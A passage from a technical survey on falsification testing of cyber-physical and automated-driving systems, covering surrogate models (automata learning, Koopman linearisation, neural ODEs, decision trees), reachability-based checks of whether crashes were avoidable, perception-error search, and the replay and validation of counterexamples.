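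The comparisons take up much of the time because they need many simulations. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) avoids some of these comparisons by using stricter requirements. When the learned machine meets the original requirement, it is checked against a stricter one, made for instance by replacing "A or B" with "A and B". If the machine breaks the stricter requirement, a single simulation tests whether the system does too. If the system does not, the tool has found a disagreement between the two without a long search. This made FalCAuN up to 66% faster on the gearbox model.

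### When black-box checking finds nothing

Black-box checking was originally meant to give proofs as well as counterexamples. If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states in the real system, conformance testing can establish that the learned machine matches the system. With six input symbols, raising the limit by one state multiplies the number of tests by about six.

Waga notes that the necessary assumptions fail for most cyber-physical systems, and treats the method purely as testing. When FalCAuN reports no counterexample, the learned machine meets the requirement and the tool ran out of time before it found another disagreement between the machine and the system. Even a machine that matched the system at every pedal setting on the grid would leave out the settings that are not on it.

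### Making a nonlinear system linear

FReaK avoids the input grid by learning a surrogate with linear equations. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues chose linear equations because algorithms can efficiently compute the reachable states of linear systems, even those with thousands of variables (*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, 2024).

The approach builds on the Koopman operator, a mathematical description of how functions of a system's state change over time. A nonlinear system can sometimes become linear when more quantities describe it. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization*, illustrate this with a system of two variables, and the following has a similar structure:

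- a(k+1) = 0.5 a(k)
- b(k+1) = 0.8 b(k) + a(k)²

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. Now add a third quantity, c = a². Halving a divides its square by four, so the system becomes:

- a(k+1) = 0.5 a(k)
- b(k+1) = 0.8 b(k) + c(k)
- c(k+1) = 0.25 c(k)

All three equations are linear. The quantities a, b and c are called observables, and the list of observables is the dictionary.

For a black box, the coefficients have to come from data. Let g(x) be the list of observables for state x. The fitting procedure places g(x₁), g(x₂), … as the columns of a matrix G, and the values one step later as the columns of G′. It then computes

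A = G′G⁺

where G⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of G. This choice makes AG as close as possible to G′ in the least-squares sense. When the system has inputs u, the model gains a term and becomes g(x(k+1)) ≈ A g(x(k)) + B u(k).

### Why the dictionary matters

Suppose a can start anywhere from −2 to 1, b starts at 0, and b must stay at or below 4 for three steps. In the only recorded run, a starts at 1 and b then takes the values 1, 1.05 and 0.90.

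With only a and b in the dictionary, the best fit for the second equation is about b(k+1) = 0.99 a(k) + 0.59 b(k). This surrogate reproduces the recorded run to within about 0.03. It predicts that b never exceeds 1.08 from any permitted start, so the surrogate easily meets the requirement.

With a² added, the same three steps determine every coefficient exactly. The surrogate now predicts that b peaks at the second step, at 1.05 times the square of the starting value of a. Starting from a = −2, the peak is 4.2, so the robustness is −0.2. Running the original equations from the same start gives b values of 4, 4.2 and 3.61, which confirms the failure.

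For a real black box, the right dictionary of observables is unknown. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability of Koopman Linearized Systems Using Random Fourier Feature Observables*, use random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the state variables. With enough of these features, a linear model can approximate many nonlinear systems, but an exact linear model may need infinitely many observables. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, add that linear models are hard to fit to systems that can settle at several points or oscillate indefinitely.

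Lifting the state also complicates the set of starting points. The surrogate treats a and c as independent numbers, although c must be the square of a. If a ranges from −2 to 1, multiplying that range by itself with simple interval arithmetic gives −2 to 4 for c, which includes negative values that a square can't take. A requirement that b stay above −1 would then appear to fail.

Bak and colleagues' 2021 method uses such ranges only for a quick first check. If that check finds a possible violation, a slower solver enforces the exact relationship between the variables. The method also splits the starting range into smaller pieces, which tightens the bounds. The problem does not arise in the gearbox model because the car always starts at rest.

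### Finding the least robust run

In a linear surrogate, every output at every moment is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. FReaK computes the reachable set and combines it with the formula, and a solver then finds the run with the lowest robustness. For a requirement that a margin h(k) never drop below zero, the problem can be written as follows, with z standing for the list of observables:

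- minimise r
- subject to z(k+1) = A z(k) + B u(k), with every input within its range
- r ≥ h(k) − M(1 − s(k)) for every step k
- each s(k) is 0 or 1, and exactly one of them is 1

M is a large constant. The variable s(k) selects the step at which the solver tries to cause the violation. At that step the third line becomes r ≥ h(k), and at every other step it is too loose to have any effect. In the example with a², starting at −2 gives margins of 0, −0.2 and 0.39. The solver selects the second step and returns r = −0.2.

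This is a mixed-integer linear program, since some of its variables must be whole numbers. FReaK runs the resulting scenario on the real system. If the system passes, FReaK adds the run to its data and fits a new surrogate.

Three yes-or-no variables are easy to handle, but a long formula with nested "always" and "eventually" operators needs many more. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies solving for these variables as the bottleneck, because the time needed can grow exponentially with their number. According to *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which uses FReaK for comparison, a weighted form of robustness reduces the problem to an ordinary linear program. The linear program is much faster to solve, but the run it finds may not be the least robust by the standard definition.

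*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) reproduces results from the 2024 competition that show where linear surrogates work well. FReaK found a violation of the 120 mph requirement after 4.5 simulations on average. For the fourth-gear requirement it needed 103, about twice as many as random sampling. A likely reason is that linear equations can approximate a steadily rising speed but represent sudden gear changes poorly.

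If the exact solver finds that the lowest robustness is positive, every run of the surrogate meets the requirement at the sampled moments. This result covers every throttle value in the permitted range, unlike FalCAuN's, but it applies only to the surrogate. The surrogate without a² would pass the same check, and its recorded run contains no sign of the failure at a = −2. To apply the result to the system, the tester would need a bound on the difference between the surrogate and the system, which fitting alone does not provide.

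### Searching a surrogate by simulation

ARIsTEO, the tool of Menghi and colleagues, fits a surrogate and then tests it in the same way as an ordinary simulator. The surrogates come from system identification, a branch of engineering that builds models from recorded inputs and outputs. One of the simplest is the ARX model, which predicts the next output from earlier outputs and inputs:

y(t) = a₁ y(t−1) + a₂ y(t−2) + … + b₁ u(t−1) + b₂ u(t−2) + …

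Fitting chooses the coefficients. The user chooses how many earlier values to include, or selects a different structure, such as a neural network.

ARIsTEO builds its first surrogate from a single run of the real model. For the satellite, one run still provides a lot of data, because it records the inputs and outputs about 2.8 million times. The falsification tool S-TaLiRo then searches the surrogate for violations. The surrogate takes little compute to run, and the experiments allow up to 1,000 runs of it per round. Each violation found is then checked with one run of the real model.

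Menghi and colleagues tried 35 versions of the surrogate on five small models and selected the one that found violations most effectively, rather than the one with the most accurate predictions. This makes sense for falsification, because a surrogate can be wrong about most scenarios as long as it leads the search to a real failure. Good results from the tool are therefore weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate in general.

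The evaluation compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo running directly on the models, for six pairs of search budgets. On a gearbox model, ARIsTEO found a violation in 85% to 100% of searches and S-TaLiRo in 4% to 13%. On two models of heating systems, neither tool succeeded in more than 13% of searches. Across all five models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations on average and took 31% less time to find them.

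The satellite was a more realistic test. Its inputs are the temperatures of four components, each set at 16 moments, so a scenario consists of 64 numbers. One requirement is that the satellite point within 2 degrees of its target throughout the day. ARIsTEO found violations of three requirements in two versions of the model, taking four hours on average for each. S-TaLiRo found none in four hours, but that was enough time for only two complete simulations. The result shows that a surrogate can make testing possible when simulations are slow, but it doesn't show that S-TaLiRo would have searched poorly with more time.

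If ARIsTEO finds nothing, the result says little even about the surrogate, because S-TaLiRo tries only some of the possible inputs.

### Replacing only the controller

Sometimes the physical model runs quickly but the neural-network controller is slow. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which neural controllers took 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear ones. The paper's tool, Synthify, imitates the network with a short program made of one or a few linear controllers. It then searches for failures using this program in place of the network.

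Synthify also divides a combined requirement into its parts. It usually tries to violate the part that looks most promising, but sometimes picks one at random so that an easy violation does not take up the whole search. On eight control systems, it found a violation 12.8 times as fast on average as PSY-TaLiRo, a newer tool related to S-TaLiRo. It needs separate access to the controller, so it does not suit a system that the tester can run only as a whole.

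### Neural networks and decision trees

FlexiFal, a tool by Kundu and colleagues, offers two kinds of surrogate. In the first, called NNFal, a neural network predicts the system's state at a given time from a starting state and a list of inputs. A counterexample is then an input for which the network's output lies in an unsafe region. Many tools already exist for finding such inputs.

Some of these tools are attacks, such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input to move the output toward the unsafe region. Others are verifiers, which try to cover the whole input range and either find an unsafe output or prove that there is none. In the experiments, the verifier Nnenum was usually faster, but it ran out of time on some of the hardest problems. On one of these, where only 0.07% of random runs failed, gradient descent succeeded in seven of ten searches and Nnenum in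 none.

NNFal accepts only requirements that the system avoid a region, so it can't handle requirements that something eventually happen or that the system stay in a gear for a minimum time. It found violations in 14 of 37 test problems.

NNFal also departs from the usual loop by excluding each spurious counterexample and searching again without retraining the network. The network's error remains, so a slightly different scenario can produce another spurious counterexample.

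Some requirements, such as the 120 mph limit, need a very accurate surrogate. At full throttle the vehicle exceeds the limit by only 0.2 mph, so a network that predicts speeds 1 mph too low would miss the violation. NNFal found a violation in one search out of ten, although its network had trained for four hours on 10 million data points.

If a verifier proves that the surrogate network never enters the unsafe region, the proof applies only to the surrogate, as FReaK's result does. A failed attack doesn't prove that either the surrogate or the real system is safe.

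FlexiFal's second surrogate, DTFal, is a decision tree that predicts robustness directly. Each branch tests a condition on the scenario, such as whether the first throttle setting is above 80, and each leaf gives the average robustness of the runs that reach it. DTFal picks the leaves with negative values, or those closest to zero if none is negative. The conditions on the path to a leaf define a box in the scenario space, and DTFal runs random scenarios from that box. If these runs don't yield enough counterexamples, DTFal adds them to the data and builds a new tree.

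DTFal works with any STL formula and found violations in 33 of the 37 problems. Part of this success comes from random sampling. A leaf's average robustness can be negative only if at least one of its runs had negative robustness, so if a tree has a negative leaf, the sample already contained a counterexample. The tree is most useful when no sampled run has failed yet, or when the tester wants many failures. In a test with an F-16 that had to avoid hitting the ground, finding one counterexample took 400 simulations and finding 50 took 500.

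Kundu and colleagues chose the number of initial simulations for each problem by trial and error, aiming for the smallest number that worked. A tester with a new system would have to repeat this trial and error. If a tree has no negative leaf, the tester learns only that the leaf averages were positive, and has no evidence about scenarios between the sampled ones.

### Learning the equations of motion

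FalConN, the tool of Kötz and colleagues, tries to recover the system's equations themselves. Its surrogate is a neural ODE, a differential equation that includes a neural network:

dx/dt = f_known(x, u, t) + f_network(x, u, t)

Engineers can put any physics they already know into the first term, so the network has to learn only the rest. Training solves the equation from the recorded starting state, compares the result with the recorded run, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

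FalConN then replaces the network with a formula found by symbolic regression, which searches for short expressions built from arithmetic, sines, cosines and exponentials that match the network's output. FalConN keeps the expression that best reproduces whole runs. This may not be the one that best matches the rates of change, because small errors in the rates can accumulate over time. In one case, a formula with a complexity score of 23 reproduced the runs better than one with a score of 30 that fitted the rates more closely.

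The last step treats falsification as an optimal control problem. A solver chooses the inputs and states at all time steps together, in order to make the robustness as low as possible. The states must obey the learned equation, which FalConN approximates with the trapezoidal rule:

x(k+1) = x(k) + (h/2) · [f(k) + f(k+1)]

Here h is the length of a step and f(k) is the rate of change at step k. Because the formula is explicit, the solver can calculate exactly how each input affects the result. The solver uses gradients, so FalConN replaces the minimum and maximum in the definition of robustness with smooth approximations.

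Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the levitating magnet, with at most ten experiments on the real model per search. It found a violation in all ten searches for each requirement, after an average of 3.0 experiments with the 3% tolerance and 2.4 with the 4% tolerance. FalConN could change the input every 0.2 seconds, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of tools that had to hold each value for longer. For example, FReaK's average for the 4% tolerance fell from 534 simulations to 31 when it could choose its own input shape.

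A third requirement specifies in detail how the magnet should settle during the first three seconds. FalConN found violations in six of ten searches. Random sampling found them in eight of ten, using far more simulations, so FalConN's four unsuccessful searches missed violations.

These misses show that a negative result is weak evidence. The solver searches for a local optimum and sometimes stops before finding one. Kötz and colleagues report that these solver failures were the most common reason for needing more than one round, and that the learned equations were usually accurate enough.

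The smoothing also adds error. With the paper's settings, the smooth maximum of 181 values can exceed the true maximum by up to 2.6, while the magnet's target position only ranges from 1 to 3. The error is usually smaller, but a replay on the real model is necessary even if the learned equation is perfect.

Kötz and colleagues wanted to evaluate the method as designed, so they did not count a real failure it found as a success if the solver had stopped early. A tester should still keep such a failure, since the replay has confirmed it.

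FalConN does not yet handle systems that switch between modes, such as the gearbox, because a smooth differential equation can't represent an instantaneous gear change.

### When a surrogate is worth building

A surrogate takes time to train before it can save any. Four hours of training takes as long as 14,400 one-second simulations, which is enough for more than nine full searches under the competition's limit. For the satellite, the same four hours would allow fewer than three simulations.

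A Koopman model, a neural ODE or NNFal's network describes the system's behaviour, so the tester can reuse it for several requirements. DTFal's tree predicts the robustness of only one formula, so it can't be reused for others. If the controller changes, the tester has to check any of these surrogates against new runs and probably refit it.

The choice also depends on the system's outputs. Koopman models and neural ODEs suit quantities that change smoothly. FalCAuN is better for gears and other outputs with a few distinct values, if a coarse set of inputs is acceptable. ARIsTEO requires the least of the system and is a reasonable choice when only a handful of real runs is possible.

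Before relying on a surrogate, the tester can compare its predictions with real runs that were not used to fit it. If its speed predictions are typically wrong by 2 mph, a predicted margin of 0.4 mph is too small to show whether the car stays below the limit. It also helps to use a few real runs on scenarios that the surrogate rates as safe, especially ones far from the existing data. In the example with a and b, a single run from a = −2 would have revealed both the missing square and the failure.

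## Using a known model of part of the system

Engineers often know part of a system well, but a learned surrogate treats all of it as unknown. For example, the equations for a braking car are simple and reliable, even when its controller is a supplier's secret and its camera images are too complicated to model. Several methods calculate what they can from the known part and simulate or learn the rest. The known part can also help engineers work out whether any controller could have avoided a failure, which they can't tell from one failing run.

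### Could any controller have avoided the crash?

Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. The follower starts braking half a second later, at no more than 6 m/s². A car that brakes at a rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so:

- the leader travels 20²/16 = 25 m;
- the follower travels 10 m before it brakes and 20²/12 ≈ 33.3 m while braking, or 43.3 m in all.

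The follower therefore needs a gap of about 18.3 m. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the follower is never slower than the leader, so the gap is smallest when both cars have stopped. If the cars start 15 m apart and the follower can't steer around the leader, they collide whatever the controller does, so the crash is not evidence of a fault in the controller. If they start 25 m apart, full braking would leave 6.7 m to spare, so a crash does show a fault.

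The result depends on what causes the half-second delay. If the brakes need that long to build up pressure, no software can remove it. If the delay is the controller's processing time, it is part of the system under test. Without the delay, the follower needs only 8.3 m, so the crash from 15 m is a fault.

Even when a crash is unavoidable, the impact speed can reveal a fault in the controller. From 15 m, a follower that brakes as described hits the stopped leader at about 6.3 m/s. If the follower hits it at 12 m/s, its controller braked too late or too gently.

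For Teach-to-Crash, Ghazal and colleagues used a rough rule that compares the clear distance ahead with v²/13 + 1.5 m, which is about 32 m at v = 20 m/s. The rule ignores the distance the car in front covers while braking, so a 25 m gap at that speed would count as too short. They warn that the rule does not replace reachability analysis.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines an avoidable scenario more exactly, as one in which, after a reaction delay, the car has some drivable path that stays on the road and touches no other vehicle, apart from one that hits it from behind. The search for this path uses the attacking vehicle's future motion, which a real driver would not know. The paper therefore also tests a fixed braking response that doesn't use this information. If that response avoids the crash, the evidence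 against the controller is stronger.

A test generator can also exclude unavoidable crashes during the search. *SaFeR* (2026) does this with the largest feasible region, the set of all states from which the best possible driving avoids a collision. But simulations usually involve one fixed way of driving, so they reveal only part of this region, and the generator may leave out some avoidable crashes. In experiments reported in *FREA* (2024), a generator with a feasibility constraint produced many near misses and the fewest severe collisions, while two generators without one caused many severe collisions.

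The share of unavoidable crashes varies widely between studies. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) set aside 141 of 3,730 simulations, or about 4%, because they contained unavoidable collisions. In Teach-to-Crash at 60 mph, more than half of all scenarios ended in a collision that did not count as avoidable under the rough rule. Part of this difference may come from how each study judged avoidability.

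### Working backwards from the crash

Two braking cars need only a short formula, but most systems need a longer calculation. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, treat testing as a game between the controller and the disturbances, such as the leader's acceleration or the curvature of the road. They calculate two sets of states:

- the controlled invariant set, from which some controller can keep the system safe forever, whatever the disturbances are;
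- the winning set of the "dual game", from which the disturbances can force a violation, whatever the controller does.

The calculation of the winning set starts with the unsafe states. It adds every state from which the disturbances can force the system into an unsafe state in one step, then every state from which they can force it into this larger set, and so on.

In an invented example, the gap between two cars shrinks each second by their closing speed. The follower's brakes can then take up to 3 m/s off the closing speed, and the leader's brakes can add up to 1 m/s. If the closing speed is 4 m/s:

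- with a gap under 4 m, the cars collide within one second;
- with a gap from 4 m to just under 6 m, the leader can force a collision within two seconds, because full braking keeps the closing speed at 2 m/s or more;
- with a gap above 6 m, a follower that brakes fully avoids a collision, because it can bring the closing speed to zero in time.

From 5.5 m, the leader can force a collision only by braking. If it does not brake, the follower can cut the closing speed to 1 m/s and then stop closing with 0.5 m left. A start at 6.5 m is a better test of the controller because the follower can always avoid a collision by braking fully, but a controller that slows the follower by only 2 m/s each second will crash if the leader brakes fully.

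Chou and colleagues look for such starting states on the boundary of the controlled invariant set, where staying safe is possible but difficult. While the state is outside the winning set, they choose disturbances with a heuristic that fits the smallest ellipsoid around the safe states and, at each step, picks the disturbance that pushes the system furthest outwards. If the controller lets the state enter the winning set, the winning strategy takes over and a violation is certain. The calculated sets are approximations, so some states between them remain unclassified.

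### The controllers that failed

For adaptive cruise control, the follower had to stay at least 4 m behind the leader and at least 1.7 seconds behind at its current speed. Chou and colleagues tested nine controllers of their own. Proportional (P) controllers respond to the current speed error, PI controllers also respond to the accumulated error, and model predictive controllers (MPC) plan several steps ahead. They also tested an open-source driving package from Comma AI. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed when started on the boundary of the invariant set.

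| Controller | Crash, no disturbance | Crash, game strategy | Crash, leader brakes fully | Any violation, game strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, lowest gain | 14 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| P, highest gain | 7 | 8 | 13 | 100 |
| PI, highest gains | 10 | 21 | 29 | 100 |
| MPC, 2 steps ahead | 9 | 9 | 17 | 100 |
| MPC, 20 steps ahead | 7 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Comma AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The game strategy made all six P and PI controllers violate a requirement in every run, but Chou and colleagues had not tuned the controllers properly. The strategy was no better than simple full braking at causing crashes, probably because it accepts any winning action, even a gentle one. When the leader slowed down, starting further inside the invariant set often led to as many failures as starting on its boundary, because the follower first sped up and then approached the leader too fast.

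Comma AI's cruise control never crashed, but the leader in this model could brake at no more than 0.97 m/s², so the result doesn't show how the software would respond to an emergency stop.

The game was more useful for lane keeping, where the disturbance was the curvature of the road and the car had to stay within 0.9 m of the lane's centre. With Comma AI's original software, the game forced the car out of the lane in every run. A simpler rule, which chose the curvature based on which side of the lane the car was on, did so in about 27% of runs. Chou and colleagues then changed one equation in the software so that it worked better with their simulation, and the car left the lane in under 4% of runs. The original failures may therefore have had more to do with the connection between the software and the simulation than with how a real car would behave.

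Chou and colleagues also ran S-TaLiRo on Comma AI. It found violations of the cruise-control requirements in 68% of its searches, but the failing run started inside the invariant set in only 51% of all searches. About a quarter of the failures therefore started outside the set, where safety may have been impossible.

If the equations are wrong, the chosen disturbances may not cause a failure on the real system. A replay would show this, but it would not show that a failure had been wrongly labelled avoidable. In the earlier example, if the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs a gap of 25 m instead of 18.3 m. The crash from 25 m would still occur in a replay, but it would no longer be clear evidence that the controller is at fault.

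### Adding sensor noise and model error

From a start inside the winning set, every controller can be made to fail, so a failure there reveals nothing about one controller in particular. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, look for failures from other starts by also choosing the sensor noise. The tester knows the equations of motion but can only query the controller for its action on a given reading. The search works backwards:

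1. Find an ambiguous sensor reading, for which every possible action would be wrong in at least one state that fits the reading.
2. Ask the controller what it does on that reading.
3. Calculate the states that fit the reading and from which this action can lead into the losing set.
4. Make these states the new target and repeat until they include a permitted start.

In one example, a vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Near the point where the controller switches between the two, noise makes the vehicle appear to be on the wrong side. The vehicle keeps changing direction until it can no longer avoid the obstacle.

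Each backward step uses the controller's output for only one reading, so a large neural network does not make the set calculations harder. The method applies only to controllers without memory and can miss failures, but it can also find rare ones. In a test on a voltage converter, the search found a violation, while ten random simulations found none.

Yang and Ozay also allow for errors in the equations. The tester sets bounds on the error, and the search accepts only scenarios that cause a violation of the requirement for every error within those bounds. If the real system stays within the bounds, each accepted scenario also makes it violate the requirement. Wider bounds are more likely to hold for the real system, but fewer scenarios qualify.

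### Learning what the simple model misses

A simple model can also guide a learned adversary. Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021) used this approach to test an adaptive cruise controller in *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*. Their adversary chooses the whole scenario before the run: the follower's starting speed, its distance from the leader, and five periods of constant acceleration for the leader over 30 seconds.

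The model first excludes starting conditions that make a crash unavoidable, using the same stopping-distance comparison as above. The follower can brake at 3.5 m/s² and the leader at about 7.9 m/s². If both are travelling at 20 m/s, the follower needs a gap of about 31.7 m, even without a reaction delay or safety margin. If the adversary proposes a shorter gap, the program replaces the scenario with the nearest permitted one.

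The fuller version also contains a simple model of the controller. An optimiser searches this model for the worst scenario and predicts its reward, R̂. The simulator then gives the actual reward, R, for the scenario it runs. The adversary receives

R + max(0, R − R̂)

If the model predicts 2 and the simulator gives 3, the adversary receives a reward of 4. If the simulator gives 1.5 instead, the adversary receives 1.5. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from scenarios that are worse for the controller than the model predicted.

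With this prior knowledge, learning found a scenario in which the cars collided after about 16 seconds, although the follower had started at a safe distance. Learning without the model and optimisation on the model alone both settled on a more obvious scenario, in which the leader immediately brakes fully. That scenario also caused a collision from a safe start but had a lower reward.

The experiment provides little evidence that the adversary can correct a poor model, because the controller under test used the same formula as the model and the simulated car differed from the model only by a small friction term. The fuller version made about as much progress as the version that only excluded unavoidable crashes. Its training converged about twice as fast as training without the model.

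If the model of the controller is wrong, the optimiser's first guesses are poor and the search wastes simulations. Wrong braking limits are more serious because they exclude scenarios before the simulator can run them. If the follower could really brake at 5 m/s², it would need a gap of only about 14.5 m at 20 m/s. The search would never try gaps between 14.5 and 31.7 m, so it would miss any failure that occurs only at those starting gaps.

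### Tests that follow a plan

For some vehicles, the tester knows the plan but not how well the vehicle will follow it. A truck in an automated quarry might have to collect stones and take them to one crusher, then another. Its tracking controller steers it along a path made of successive target points. If a test used an arbitrary path, the truck could fail on a journey it would never make in practice.

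In *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, Gu and Enoiu generate suitable paths with Uppaal Stratego, a tool that combines model checking and learning. They describe the mission as a timed game in which the truck controls when each action starts and the environment controls when it ends, within set limits. The tool first produces a plan that completes the mission however long each action takes within those limits.

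The plan leaves out details such as speed and turning angle. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each action in each state, fills them in. The reward is higher for paths that meet specified conditions, such as reaching a crusher on time and stopping there. Each path then tests the tracking controller.

Learning relies on random simulations, so it does not guarantee that the paths match the plan. The model checker therefore examines every behaviour that the models allow and verifies that:

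- the plan and the detailed movements start and finish each action together, which preserves the planned travel times;
- every route through the plan completes the mission;
- every detailed path also completes it.

The last two checks also identify which learned choices the mission needs, and the tool removes the rest. In the quarry study, all the checks together took less than a second per case.

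Gu and Enoiu generated paths with target points every 10, 5 or 1 time units. Generating ten tests took 1.5, 4.2 and 26.4 seconds respectively, and the tests found 1, 2 and 11 faults. A fault was a point at which the simulated truck strayed too far from its path and did not return in time. The faults tended to occur where the turning angle changed sharply, so several of the 11 may have the same cause. Gu and Enoiu had set the permitted deviation below the theoretical bound, so a fault did not necessarily put the truck in danger. They did not compare the tests with random paths, so the benefit of learning is unclear.

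The model checker's conclusions depend on the travel and task times in the model. If a loaded truck takes longer than the assumed maximum, the real mission may go wrong even though the plan passed every check. The generated tests would not include this late arrival, because they all use the assumed times.

### Finding where perception errors matter

The physics of a system with a camera-based controller is often easier to model than the camera images. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values, and many recognition errors have no effect on safety. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) therefore use a model of the rest of the system to decide which images to examine.

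They first replace the neural network with two imaginary versions, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Neither version needs images, so the tester can simulate many combinations of speed and distance cheaply. Comparing the results sorts these starts into groups:

| Always right | Always wrong | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Crash | Perfect perception would not prevent the failure |
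| Safe | Safe | Consistently wrong perception does not cause a failure |
| Safe | Crash | A perception error may cause a failure |

The last row is the region of uncertainty. A separate program searches this region for images that the real network gets wrong. A final simulation with the real network tests whether these errors cause a crash.

Dreossi and colleagues applied this approach to an automatic emergency brake. The car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. The system used radar to measure distances within 30 m, and relied on a camera and a neural network at longer distances. They varied the stationary vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, instead of searching all possible images.

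They sampled 1,000 pictures, spread evenly over these three quantities, and interpolated between the results to predict where the network would fail. The predictions disagreed with the output of the network AlexNet on about 9% of 300 further pictures. AlexNet often missed a vehicle in the middle of the road but recognised one to either side. The table shows the results of running the whole system with selected pictures.

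| Speed | Starting distance | Vehicle's position in the picture | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | centre | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | centre | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | centre | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | left | 12.41 |

Moving the vehicle to one side turned two of the crashes into safe stops, which is good evidence that the recognition error contributed to those crashes. Other errors were harmless. For example, the robustness was 7.67 at 25 mph from 45 m. Another network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a vehicle about 5 m away, but this had no effect because the radar was already in use.

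The crashes may also reveal a weakness in the braking rule. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 25 mph needs about 16 m to stop. The radar covers the last 30 m, so a better rule could probably have prevented the first crash in the table even though the camera missed the vehicle.

In a second study, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows. Its network classified 95% of the validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues skipped the two imaginary versions and searched directly for errors by varying the cow's position, its rotation, and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision.

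The always-wrong version may not be the worst case. If a camera never detects an obstacle in the next lane, the car may pass it safely, but if the detection comes and goes, the car may swerve. The search would ignore this starting condition because the car would be safe with both imaginary versions.

A wrong model of the car has a similar effect. If the model brakes better than the real car, a starting state may count as safe even if perception is always wrong, so the search will not examine any images there. The final simulation rejects false alarms only if it represents the car more accurately than the model does. A few runs with real images just outside the region of uncertainty would help check its boundary.

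## Checking that a reported failure is real and useful

A search can report a wrong counterexample even if it ran the real simulator at every step. Someone may have mistyped the formula, or the saved input may differ from the one that ran. If the simulator varies from run to run, the failure may not happen again. Before engineers start a repair, a tester should replay the failure, check how stable it is and find its cause.

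### Replaying the saved input

In the annual falsification competition, each team submits the inputs that produced its counterexamples, and a separate program called the validator checks them. According to Khandait and colleagues, the validator in the 2026 edition checks that the input stays within the permitted range, that it violates the requirement when run on the reference model, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict.

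The range check rejected some counterexamples that ARIsTEO had found on the engine model. The throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. It did in ARIsTEO's simulations, but some values were so close to the limit that they became exactly 61.2 when rounded for the results file. The difference matters because the model's power mode, which has its own requirement, begins at 61.2 degrees. Storing 17 significant digits would prevent this, because that preserves a double-precision number exactly. Another option is to end the search range slightly below 61.2 degrees.

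Khandait and colleagues leave some mismatches unexplained. For two requirements on the same engine model, Part-X, another search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, reported a violation in all ten attempts, but the validator confirmed none of them. The validator also failed to confirm ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's results for the levitating magnet. The organisers plan to check the validator itself for bugs.

*ARCH-COMP 2021* (Ernst and colleagues, 2021) describes errors found in the first year of validation. One team had copied a formula wrongly, and a shared file gave the brake's upper limit as 350 instead of 325. FalStar, a competing tool that also contained the validator, had the wrong limits for one requirement, so the validator rejected correct results from other tools. A monitor is a better check if someone writes it from the requirement's original wording, without copying any tool's settings.

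The replay must also rebuild the input signal as the original run did. If a file lists only the control points, replaying it correctly depends on whether the original run held each value or joined the points with lines. Some teams avoided this problem by recording the signal's value at short intervals.

To allow for numerical differences, the 2021 organisers accepted a reported violation even if the replay gave a slightly positive robustness. For the 120 mph requirement, the tolerance was 1.2 mph, six times the amount by which full throttle exceeds the limit, so the near miss at 119.6 mph would have counted as confirmed if a tool had reported it as a violation. The tolerance can be much smaller when the settings match. FalStar's results changed by about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴ when the organisers replayed them in the next release of MATLAB.

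### Behaviour between samples

In 2021, the validator confirmed only 12 of FalCAuN's 172 counterexamples to three conditional gearbox requirements. FalCAuN evaluated signals only at separate moments. One of the requirements limits the car to 35 mph, but only if engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm. Suppose the car exceeds 35 mph, and the engine is below 3,000 rpm at every sample but briefly reaches 3,018 rpm between two of them. The requirement appears violated at the samples, but in the full recording the condition is false, so the requirement holds with a robustness of 18. Ernst and colleagues report an average robustness of about 18 for FalCAuN's replays on these requirements.

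For a plain "always" requirement, sampling causes the opposite error, a missed violation. If the speed must always stay at or below 120 mph, a sample above that limit is a real violation, but a brief peak between samples goes unnoticed. The current version of FalCAuN can record the highest and lowest values between samples, which prevents these errors unless the formula nests one time operator inside another.

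A rejected counterexample may still be worth keeping. Ernst and colleagues point out that a near miss can reveal a design with too little margin for error.

### Failures that come and go

The gearbox model gives the same result every time, but many simulators do not. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant differences between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions. The controller's behavior can also vary between runs. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), many failures of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, were not fully reproducible, partly because Apollo is not deterministic.

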